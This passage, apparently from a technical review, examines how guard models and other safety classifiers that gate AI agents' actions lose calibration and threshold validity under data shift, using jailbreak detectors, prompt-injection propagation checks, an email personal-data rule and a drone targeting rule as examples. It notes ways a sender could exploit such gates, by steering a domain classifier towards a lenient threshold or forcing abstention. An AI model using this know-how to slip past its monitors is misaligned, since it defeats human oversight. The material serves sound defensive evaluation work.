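Meta trained Llama Guard on replies from Llama models, which may explain its better result on Llama 2. But the other two guards were trained on replies from a wider range of models, and their results still varied a great deal. Some of the variation is probably noise, because dividing the data by the model that wrote each reply left small groups. If a company replaces the model behind its assistant, the guard's calibration may change immediately, even if users ask the same questions.

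Two further tests by Liu and colleagues suggest why the scores are so fragile. In the first, Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the whole prompt was a blank space and 18.2% when it was the single word "unsafe". In the second, Llama Guard 3 assessed blank replies, which are harmless whatever the prompt. Its average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one, so it was partly scoring the prompt, though its task was to score the reply.

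Recalibration gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one small data set and applied it to the others. On replies, this lowered average ECE for eight of the nine guards, but by only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. It raised the ECE of the best-calibrated guard from 11.4% to 14.5%. Another method, contextual calibration, measures a guard's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" on blank input and divides it out of later scores. It helped five of six guards on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

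### Guard models since 2024

Some later guards are much better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. A guard that reasoned before answering produced much less useful scores, because 99.8% of them were 0 or 1. When its false-positive rate was held to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it caught. Temperature scaling and the prevalence correction both leave a score of exactly 1 unchanged, so neither can repair these scores.

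*ProbGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained to estimate the probability that an unfinished answer will turn out to be unsafe. Across nine combinations of model and data set, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 71.9% lower than the best alternative's. This suggests that training a guard to predict a probability works better than training it to choose a word and deriving a probability afterwards.

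*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score depends on which assumption gives the better result. Across test sets outside its training data, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones.

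LLaDA-Guard converts its scores to probabilities with a formula that assumes half of all texts are unsafe. If one text in twenty is unsafe, even a perfect version of the model would need the prevalence correction.

Other recent measurements are less favourable. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained existing guards to be more robust to changes in wording. ECE fell by 35 to 40% for the Llama Guard models, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of at least 0.23 on one benchmark. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict whether a guard's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar data sets the best had an ECE of 0.206, although the models were still good at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones.

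On benchmarks with no known overlap with the guards' training data, Hu found an average ECE of 0.13 for dedicated guards and 0.205 for general language models. Fitting one temperature per general model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The fitted temperature for Llama 3.1 8B was 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. But Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the result shows how well recalibration works when the data have not changed.

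### Why a correction fitted on old data can't detect a new shift

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all produce a fixed function from old scores to new ones. If the function turns 0.95 into 0.80, it does so for every input that scores 0.95, even after the data change. Its only input is the score, so it can respond to a shift only if the score changes in the right way.

Collecting unlabelled data from the new setting does not fully solve this. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example. Suppose every new case looks the same and gets the same score, but a quarter of the cases are positive in one world and three quarters are in another. The unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so any method has to output the same number in both. If it outputs 0.5, it is wrong by 0.25 either way, and any other number is wrong by more in one of the worlds. Only labels, or an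 assumption about what has stayed the same, can distinguish the two worlds.

If only the inputs have changed, as is commonly assumed, an engineer can refit the correction with more weight on old labelled cases that resemble the new data. This method is called importance weighting. It reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 when Afrin and Shihab built data to fit the assumption. It did not help when they moved judges between real tasks, such as from maths to summaries. A simple text classifier could identify almost perfectly which task a question came from, so the old data contained hardly any cases that resembled the new ones.

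That text classifier detected that the inputs had changed. A monitor of this kind is useful as an alarm, but it can't show whether the scores are still calibrated. It would also miss a change that affected only the meaning of the label.

A fall in accuracy is also an unreliable sign that calibration has been lost. In another of Afrin and Shihab's examples, half the cases score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and the scores are calibrated. Then the relationship reverses, so that cases scored 0.25 are true 75% of the time and cases scored 0.75 are true 25% of the time. The distribution of scores is unchanged and half the cases are still true, but every score now differs from the true rate by 0.5. In their experiments, the scores estimated whether an answer was correct, and the change in the share of correct answers between two tasks was only weakly related to whether recalibration helped.

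The full audit covered thirteen judges, eight kinds of task and 1,176 moves from one task to another. The table gives results for the main group of 448 moves.

| Correction | Average ECE | Moves with a worse Brier score than the raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the old task | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on the old task | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all the other tasks | 0.271 | 17% |
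| Label-free prevalence correction | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 0.254 | 9% |

Temperature scaling often helped even when the temperature was fitted on a different task, because most of these judges were overconfident on every task and any reduction in confidence improved their calibration. Even with 16 labels from the new task, the ECE was 0.254, which is very high for a gate that relies on a threshold of 0.95. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because each test had only 24 items and so small a sample tends to inflate ECE.

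Proving that an old calibration correction has failed takes far more labels than replacing it. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that raises an alarm only when it can establish that calibration error exceeds a chosen limit. With 1,024 labels from each task, the test detected about 13% of failures. An engineer with few labels should therefore use them to fit a new correction, setting some aside to check the result.

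### Would better models solve the problem?

Several results give reason to hope that better models will stay better calibrated when the data change. Newer image models did so on shifted web photographs, and foundation models did better than networks trained from scratch under all kinds of real shift. The stronger judges in Afrin and Shihab's audit also started with better Brier scores (lower is better). The average was 0.414 for the eight main judges, 0.299 for four stronger ones and 0.232 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the audit.

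A more accurate classifier is also less sensitive to prevalence, and one that was always right would need no correction. This is because greater accuracy allows more scores to be close to 0 or 1 and still be calibrated. When prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, the correct probability for a case with a calibrated score of 0.95 drops to 0.50, but for a case with a calibrated score of 0.999 it drops only to 0.98.

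A newer model is not always better for a given predicate. In tests by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 ranked unsafe texts less well on average than the smaller Llama Guard 3. Among the satellite encoders, even recent foundation models built for such images failed under cloud. A model's strength on familiar data seems to help most when the new data resemble something in its training, which is hard to know in advance for a private company's email or a military sensor.

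Old corrections can also do more harm when the model is better. Platt scaling fitted on the old task improved the weaker judges' Brier scores on average, but it worsened the four stronger judges' scores in 55% of moves. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score by 0.052. A stronger judge has less overconfidence to remove, so a correction from the wrong task is more likely to add an error than to remove one. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the evidence includes only one frontier judge, which is now more than a year old.

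When a company changes its policy, the meaning of a label can change too. A model can't infer this from the messages it reads, so someone has to state the new definition. A capable language model can take the definition as an instruction, which is an advantage over a classifier that needs retraining, but its scores may depend on details of the instruction that shouldn't matter. Hu reworded the instructions for four models on three benchmarks, and the tendency to flag too much or too little stayed the same in 11 of the 12 combinations. But swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the tendency in four of the 12.

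Engineers may well need fewer labels with better models, but labels still helped the stronger judges. Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score by 0.052 on average and did not raise it in any of the model's 56 moves.

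## Choosing a threshold and keeping it valid

Each predicate that relies on a classifier needs a threshold, the score at which the gate starts treating the predicate as true. An engineer can set it by weighing how bad false positives and false negatives are, or can fix one error rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be. Either way, the threshold suits one population of cases, and several studies from 2026 found that such thresholds often fail on another.

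### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a classifier gives a calibrated probability p that a predicate is true. If the gate treats the predicate as true, it makes a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false-alarm. If it treats the predicate as false, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Treating it as true is cheaper when

`(1 − p) × C_false-alarm < p × C_miss`

which rearranges to

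`p > C_false-alarm / (C_false-alarm + C_miss)`

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any two-class decision. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs and is 0.5 when they are equal.

A false alarm on "target discriminated" can kill people who were never lawful targets, while a miss loses a chance to strike that may come again. If mission planners judge the false alarm to be 99 times as bad as the miss, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. For the personal-data judge, a miss is usually the worse error. If a leak is 19 times as bad as a needlessly blocked email, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05.

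Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.95 is the best choice only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Planners may object that nobody can put a price on a civilian's life, but writing that judgment down as a ratio at least lets other people dispute it.

The engineer should use the costs of the gate's errors, which for the email rule means estimating the cost of a miss on messages to unapproved recipients. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. An engineer who counts a delivered email as a gain and a wrongly blocked one as an equal loss has counted the same benefit twice.

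The harm from an error can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes the general method, which sets a separate threshold for each record. If a leak does as much harm per person named as wrongly blocking one email, the threshold for blocking is 0.5 for a message about one patient and 0.01 for a file on 99 patients.

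The formula works only with calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses. Suppose the drone's threshold is 0.99 because a wrong acceptance is 99 times as bad as a miss, but targets with that score are correctly identified only 95% of the time. If a miss counts as one unit of loss, accepting such a target has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99, or 4.95 units, while rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.95. The gate still accepts the target because its score meets the threshold. When a classifier ranks well but gives distorted probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment, which means trying many thresholds on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest total loss.

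### Thresholds from a fixed error rate

The other two methods do not need calibrated scores. To hold false alarms to a rate α, the engineer collects cases in which the predicate is false, scores them, and picks the score that only a share α of them exceed:

`τ = the (1 − α) quantile of scores on cases where the predicate is false`

With 200 messages that contain no personal data and a 5% budget, this is the 190th score counting from the lowest, which leaves ten above it. To hold misses to a rate β, the engineer instead uses cases in which the predicate is true:

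`τ = the β quantile of scores on cases where the predicate is true`

The gate error that each method limits depends on the rule.

| Method | What it needs | Limits in the email rule | Limits for "target discriminated" | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Calibrated probabilities and a cost ratio | Expected cost | Expected cost | Both error rates |
| Fixed false-alarm rate | Cases where the predicate is false | Wrongful blocks | Wrongful permissions | Misses |
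| Fixed miss rate | Cases where the predicate is true | Wrongful permissions | Wrongful blocks | False alarms |

Designers of text guards usually fix the false-alarm rate, probably because harmless messages are plentiful and labelled violations are scarce. For the email rule, misses are more dangerous than false alarms, so limiting misses would be better, but this can cause many more false alarms. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of regulatory violations with an AUROC of 0.952. At the threshold that caught 95% of violations, it also flagged 27.7% of the compliant cases. A threshold set on known violations also guarantees nothing about kinds of violation missing from the sample.

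A quantile from a sample is only an estimate. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives a bound on the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the budget. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n scores from cases where the predicate is false, that chance is at most

`Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)`

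If the threshold is the 190th of 200 scores and the budget is 5%, the bound on the risk of exceeding the budget is 58%, so this obvious choice may be more likely than not to exceed it. Getting the bound below 5% requires moving the threshold up to the 196th score, which has only four above it. If the threshold is the highest score, the bound is (1 − α)^n, which for a 1% budget falls below 5% once there are 299 cases.

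This safety margin lowers the detection rate. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) screened emails with Claude Sonnet 4 and compared ordinary thresholds with conformal ones, which include such a margin. The conformal threshold cut false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

### When violations are rare

Suppose a judge detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, and one case in 1,000 is a violation. Of 100,000 cases, 100 are violations and 99,900 are harmless.

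| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless cases | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. If the judge caught every violation, 100 of 1,099 alarms would be real, which is still about 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

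Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If the gate blocks every flagged case, it wrongly blocks 999 cases to prevent 95 wrongful permissions, which is worthwhile if a wrongful permission is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a wrongful block. If a person reviews every alarm, 11 out of 12 will be false, and the reviewer may well stop looking carefully.

Because attacks are rare, the common practice of choosing a threshold by its F1 score on a benchmark is also risky. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report results for their commercial prompt filter at two thresholds. The first detected 98.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts, while the second detected 95.4% and wrongly flagged 1.0%. The first had the better F1 (98.7% against 97.4%), but roughly three quarters of the test prompts were attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the second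 would have the better F1, because about 9% of its alarms would be real, compared with about 2% of the first's.

Maximizing F1 also does not identify a precise threshold. When Goehausen and Sousa picked the best threshold separately on each of five subsets of their data, the thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, although F1 on the held-out cases stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%.

### Do thresholds hold on new data?

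*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreak prompts in a language model's internal activity. The paper set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 curated instructions, then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. The false-alarm rate of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it monitored. On a second collection of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of a language model with either one of the four detectors or a simpler text-based filter.

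This is probably because curated instructions score lower than the prompts people actually type. Another reason they scored low on MTK is that its reference examples of harmless text came partly from the same collection. The small calibration set does not explain the result. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone could have pushed the rate to about 9%, and most combinations were above that. MTK also produced fewer false alarms when its thresholds were set on equally small samples of real prompts.

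Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back near the budget but lowered detection. The table shows MTK's results for two of the four language models, with detection averaged over twelve jailbreak families.

| Language model | Threshold set on | False alarms on real prompts | Jailbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Curated instructions | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 | Real prompts | 5.4% | 57.0% |
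| Llama 3 | Curated instructions | 11.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 | Real prompts | 3.2% | 74.2% |

On real prompts, no single threshold gave both 5% false alarms and well over 90% detection, although the curated results alone would have led a reader to expect both.

Sadhu and colleagues tested the same question across 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection and health privacy. They fitted their detector and its threshold on one domain and applied both to another, for all 380 ordered pairs. Ranking barely changed, with an average AUROC of 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains. But a threshold set for 5% false alarms produced a median false alarm rate of 7% in other domains, and between 26% and 31% at the 95th percentile. Calibration also worsened, with ECE rising from 0.023 to 0.156. Some of the spread is probably noise, because each domain's test set had only 16 to 100 pairs of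 cases.

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) examined a classifier that flags an agent's reply when it closely resembles the records the agent has read, since this may mean a planted instruction is spreading. A revised threshold produced no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two agent models. On 192 new legitimate replies from each, it produced 15 alerts for one model and 69 for the other. Only one of the models passed on planted instructions, and the revised threshold caught one of its 19 replies that did so, compared with 11 at the original threshold of 0.5.

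Seeing no alerts in 192 independent cases would normally put the true alert rate below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. But Xiao's replies were not independent, because they came from only 24 request templates. The new replies used different templates and different source formats, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two changes. Much of the trouble comes from the score, which measures copying, because many of the legitimate requests asked the agent to quote or reuse a text.

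Better-calibrated probabilities don't necessarily keep false alarms at the intended rate on new data. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on one collection of images gave rates of 16% to 17% on another, averaged over seven models. With calibrated scores, the rates were 17% to 20%.

Replacing the classifier can also invalidate a threshold, even when the data stay the same. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied more than threefold across the models, and one model's F1 fell by 28 points when it used another model's threshold.

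Some thresholds stay valid on new data but are not always useful there. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) applied thresholds set on one collection of network-security alerts to another, and errors stayed under its 5% limit in all eight tests. In the worst test, however, the system passed 95.7% of cases to a person. The threshold came from a two-class problem and was far too cautious for a three-class one.

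### Why a high AUROC allows this

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within the test set. Suppose that in one department harmless messages score between 0.1 and 0.4, and messages with personal data score between 0.6 and 0.9. In another department the ranges are 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.8 to 0.95. AUROC is a perfect 1 in both, but a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors in the first department and flags every message in the second. Averaging the two AUROCs would hide the problem, while pooling the messages before computing AUROC would reveal some of it, because some harmless messages from the second department outscore some sensitive ones from the first.

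A high AUROC can also hide a failure within a single population, because it averages performance over every possible false-alarm rate, while a gate runs at only one. Suppose 8% of harmless prompts score above every attack and the other 92% score below, giving an AUROC of 0.92. With a 5% false-alarm budget, the threshold falls among the high-scoring harmless prompts and the detector catches no attacks, though a budget slightly above 8% would let it catch all of them.

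Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly the same pattern. For one jailbreak family on Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942, but it detected only 11.4% of the prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. On Llama 3, its AUROC for the same family was 0.918, but it detected only 0.2% of the prompts. When the false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

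A more useful test result is therefore the detection rate at the intended false-alarm rate, reported separately for each kind of violation. Lek and colleagues add the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. A threshold of 0.9 would pass these errors to the rules as facts. Qwen3Guard made noticeably more of them than LLaDA-Guard did.

### Separate thresholds for each domain

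If a classifier still ranks inputs well in a new domain, a new threshold can recover much of the lost performance. Sadhu and colleagues tested several safety guards on regulatory violations, which the guards were not trained to find. At their default thresholds, the guards caught only 8% to 22% of violations. Fitting a threshold on ten labelled pairs from each domain raised Qwen3Guard's F1 from 0.16 to 0.80 and WildGuard's from 0.12 to 0.72.

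*FlexGuard* (2026), a guard that scores risk from 0 to 100, offers two ways to set the threshold for a customer. The simpler is to use a preset of 20, 40 or 60 for a strict, moderate or loose policy. This needs no labels, but it assumes that a score of 40, for example, indicates the same level of risk in every deployment. The more careful way is to fit the threshold to a small labelled set from the customer.

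Ten pairs can't establish a low error rate, though they may be enough to improve F1. The highest-score method needs 299 cases per domain for a 1% false-alarm limit, or 5,980 for 20 domains. Even then, each threshold has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, so at least one of the 20 might well do so. For a 95% chance that all 20 stay within their limits, the method needs 597 cases per domain, or nearly 12,000 in total. Larger samples also allow less cautious thresholds. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, the system decided 89.5% of cases without a person when it had 50 calibration cases and 95.4% when it had 100, with little improvement after that.

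The gate also needs each case's domain to select the right threshold. A trusted record, such as the account that sent the message, can identify the domain exactly. If another classifier has to predict it, errors put cases under the wrong threshold, and a sender who can influence the prediction can aim for the most lenient threshold.

Resetting a threshold cannot restore detection when a classifier no longer reliably ranks unsafe cases above harmless ones. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of unsafe requests about images on one benchmark and tested them on another, in both directions. In one direction, thresholds set for 5% false alarms on the original benchmark produced 55% to 80% on the new one. Resetting the thresholds on harmless cases from the new benchmark necessarily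 brought false alarms back to about 5%, because the same cases were used to set and test them. But average detection was only 6% to 14%, compared with 34% to 89% for detectors trained on the new benchmark. Even with thresholds chosen using the test labels, detection reached no more than 15%.

In that situation the classifier needs new training data or a new design. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their misuse detectors failed on inputs much longer than those in training, and broad reliability required both a different architecture and more varied training data.

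Adjusting the threshold cannot correct a classifier whose scores don't depend on the written rule. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from each case, their detector's average AUROC changed by only 0.003, so it was recognising scenarios that sound like violations in general. If a company relaxed one of its rules, such a detector would keep flagging the same cases, and raising the threshold to stop this would also let through violations of the unchanged rules.

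After setting a threshold, an engineer can watch for some failures without labels. When violations are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the alarm rate is close to the false-alarm rate. In the example with one violation per 1,000 cases, the alarm rate is 1.09% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. If the alarm rate jumps to 5%, either the threshold no longer keeps the false-alarm rate near 1% or violations have become far more common, and labelling a few dozen alarms will show which.

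Misses are much harder to monitor. In the same example, the gate lets through 98,906 cases, of which five are violations, so an engineer labelling them at random would have to read about 20,000 to expect to find one. Starting with the highest-scoring cases below the threshold usually finds misses sooner, but it finds only those that the judge scored just below the threshold.

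## Abstaining when a fact is uncertain

With a threshold of 0.5, a message that scores 0.49 for personal data counts as containing none, just like one that scores 0.01. A gate can avoid this by using two thresholds, for example by treating the predicate as false below 0.05, true above 0.95 and unknown in between. A classifier *abstains* when its score falls in the middle range, and the rules then have to handle "unknown" as a third value.

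### Rules with unknown facts

The logician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic suits this purpose. An unknown fact is either true or false, so a rule's result is known if it would be the same either way. For instance, "false AND unknown" is false, because AND needs both inputs to be true, while "NOT unknown" is unknown. The order of the inputs doesn't matter.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
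| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| False | False | False | False |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The email rule blocks personal data sent to unapproved recipients. Suppose the judge abstains on whether a message contains personal data. If the recipient is approved, the blocking condition is false whatever the message contains, so the email can go. If the recipient is not approved, the condition is unknown, and the gate still has to handle the email.

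A gate that allows only true or false often treats an unknown fact as false, because nothing has established that it is true. Whether this is safe depends on the rule.

| Rule | Unknown fact | Result if the gate reads it as false |
|---|---|---|
| `PERMIT only if TargetDiscriminated` | Target discriminated | No strike |
| `BLOCK if ContainsPersonalData AND NOT RecipientApproved` (recipient not approved) | Contains personal data | Email sent |

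Treating "unknown" as false is cautious in the permission rule, like the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. It is unsafe in the prohibition, because the gate then sends every message the judge could not assess. The drone rule contains both kinds of predicate, since it permits a strike only if the target is discriminated and no protected site is near. When either fact is unknown, the rule should assume that the target is not discriminated or that a protected site is near, respectively.

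No single default is safe for a predicate that appears both with and without a NOT. The earlier rule about patient data permits a message if it has patient data and is encrypted, or has no patient data and goes to an approved recipient. An encrypted message to an approved recipient is therefore permitted whether or not it has patient data. But if the judge abstains on whether it does, Kleene's tables give "unknown OR unknown", which is unknown, because they evaluate the two appearances of the predicate separately. Evaluating the whole rule once with the fact true and once with it false gives the right answer, though ten unknown facts would require 1,024 evaluations.

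### How XACML handles missing facts

Access-control software, which decides who may open which files and records, has long had to deal with missing facts. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is an industry standard for writing access-control rules. A decision can be Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. Indeterminate means that the software could not evaluate the rules, for example because a fact was missing. The standard's tables for matching a request to a policy are the same as Kleene's tables for AND and OR. The standard was not designed for classifiers, but an engineer could treat a classifier's abstention as a missing fact.

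XACML also records which decisions an uncertain rule could have produced. A prohibition with an unknown condition gives Indeterminate{D}, meaning it could have produced a Deny but never a Permit. A permission with an unknown condition gives Indeterminate{P}, and a group of rules that could have produced either decision gives Indeterminate{DP}.

When several rules apply, a *combining algorithm* merges their results. For example, one rule may generally permit the assistant to send email while another prohibits personal data, and it may be unknown whether the prohibition applies to a particular message.

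| Combining algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides (a Deny beats a Permit) | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Permit-overrides (a Permit beats a Deny) | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit (Deny unless some rule permits) | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny (Permit unless some rule denies) | Permit |
| First-applicable, with the prohibition listed first | Indeterminate |

Three of the five send the email. Deny-unless-permit sounds cautious, but one general permission is enough to override any prohibition, whether uncertain or definite.

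When an XACML decision is Indeterminate, the enforcement point, which carries out decisions, still has to allow or refuse the request. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses everything except an explicit Permit, while a permit-biased one allows everything except an explicit Deny. XACML also defines a basic enforcement point whose behaviour on Indeterminate is undefined, so an engineer who chooses it has to specify that behaviour separately.

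XACML returns Indeterminate for a missing fact only if the rule's author has marked that fact as one that must be present. Otherwise, any comparison with it comes out false. OASIS warns about a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the credit record is unavailable, the software may grant access it should have refused, and a person may be able to hide the record through privacy controls. OASIS advises policy writers to avoid such negative rules if possible. A sender who can make a classifier abstain, perhaps by garbling a message, could exploit a prohibition in the same way. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps the Indeterminate result.

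### When to abstain

Researchers call a classifier that may decline to answer a *selective classifier*. C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when it should decline. As Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, present the rule, the classifier should answer only if the expected cost of its best answer is less than ε, the cost of abstaining. If every wrong answer costs 1, this becomes

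`answer only if the probability of the likelier answer > 1 − ε`

With ε = 0.05, a yes-or-no classifier abstains on scores between 0.05 and 0.95.

The range is lopsided when one error is worse than the other. Suppose a needlessly blocked email counts as a loss of 1, a leaked one as 19, and asking a person as 0.2. Sending a message with probability p of containing personal data has an expected loss of 19p, which is below 0.2 only if p is under about 0.011. Blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is below 0.2 only if p is over 0.8. The gate should refer everything in between to a person. The range shrinks as the loss assigned to review rises, and it disappears at 0.95, leaving the ordinary threshold of 0.05. These limits also assume calibrated scores.

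Two numbers describe how well abstention works: *coverage*, the share of cases the classifier answers, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold for answering usually lowers both, and plotting selective risk against coverage at every threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*.

In *ShiftGuard*, for example, a classifier sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten classes and got 708 wrong. The system then abstained whenever the classifier's probabilities were too evenly spread over the classes.

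| | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% |
| Answered | 8,482 | about 174 | 2.05% |
| Declined | 1,518 | about 534 | 35% |

Abstaining on 15% of the photographs removed about three quarters of the classifier's 708 errors, but also excluded about 984 photographs it had classified correctly. Adding a measure of how far each photograph lay from typical members of its class to the score worsened the results, with 80.6% of photographs answered and an error rate of 2.21%.

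### Why calibration doesn't improve the curve

Recalibration can help an engineer choose a threshold, but it usually changes the risk-coverage curve very little. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain that the curve depends on how a score ranks cases by the classifier's likelihood of being right. Recalibration rarely changes that ranking, so a classifier that answers the top 80% of cases will answer nearly the same cases as before and make nearly the same errors.

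In tests on photographs, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but had almost no effect on the gap between the actual and ideal curves. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, because it changed which cases ranked highest. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against replacing each score with its bin's average. All the cases in a bin then have the same score, so the choice of which of them to answer is effectively random.

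Some of the gap can't be removed. If a photograph is too ambiguous for anyone to label reliably, even the best possible classifier has to guess or abstain.

### Does abstention work when the data change?

A classifier would handle new data safely if its confidence fell whenever its accuracy did, because it would abstain more often. Rabanser and Papernot tested whether this happens on increasingly corrupted photographs and on cancer-detection tissue slides from a different hospital than the training slides. The curve fell further below the ideal as the corruption increased, and also on the new hospital's slides. Abstention no longer separated easy cases from hard ones, so more of the errors were among the cases the classifier answered.

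Liang and colleagues had earlier argued that a selective classifier should be judged on its errors across three kinds of input together: familiar data, familiar classes that look different, and inputs that belong to no known class. They proposed scoring confidence by the margin between the two largest logits instead of by the highest probability. This can help when there are many classes, but for a yes-or-no predicate with two logits, the highest probability depends only on that margin, so both scores rank cases identically.

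Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. It implies that the best score for an input x is a likelihood ratio:

`s(x) = (density of x among correctly answered cases) / (density of x among wrongly answered cases)`

Nobody knows these densities exactly. One of the methods estimates the ratio by comparing an input's distance from training cases that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. The table gives the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The rows for sketches and corrupted photographs also include ordinary photographs.

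| Test data | Highest probability | Logit margin | Likelihood ratio plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 9.1% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| With sketches | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| With corrupted photographs | 15.1% | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| Product reviews, shifted | 13.9% | 14.1% | 13.8% |

The choice of score made a large difference when sorting photographs into a thousand classes and almost none when classifying reviews. A judge that checks for personal data is probably closer to the review task, since it reads text and chooses between only two answers.

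Even the best score's average error nearly tripled when corrupted photographs were added, mostly because the classifier itself became less accurate. Heng and Soh also report a measure that adjusts for accuracy, on which 0 is ideal and 1 is random. On that measure, the score did about as well with corrupted photographs (0.175) as without them (0.187). This is more encouraging than Rabanser and Papernot's result. The difference may arise because Heng and Soh mixed clean and corrupted photographs, and telling a clean photograph from a badly corrupted one is easier than finding the errors among photographs that are all corrupted. A gate on a drone flying in fog, where all the inputs have changed, is closer to the harder test.

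*ShiftGuard* adds nothing on this question. Despite its name, the study used only familiar, undistorted photographs.

### Confident mistakes

A classifier abstains when its confidence is low, so abstention can't catch its confident errors. The overconfident drone classifier described earlier is right only 80% of the time when it gives a score of 0.99. A gate that abstains on scores between 0.05 and 0.95 refers none of those targets, so the 20% that are wrong reach the rules as facts, and they still would if the upper limit were raised to 0.98. The reasoning guard mentioned earlier, which scored almost every case exactly 0 or 1, would hardly ever abstain.

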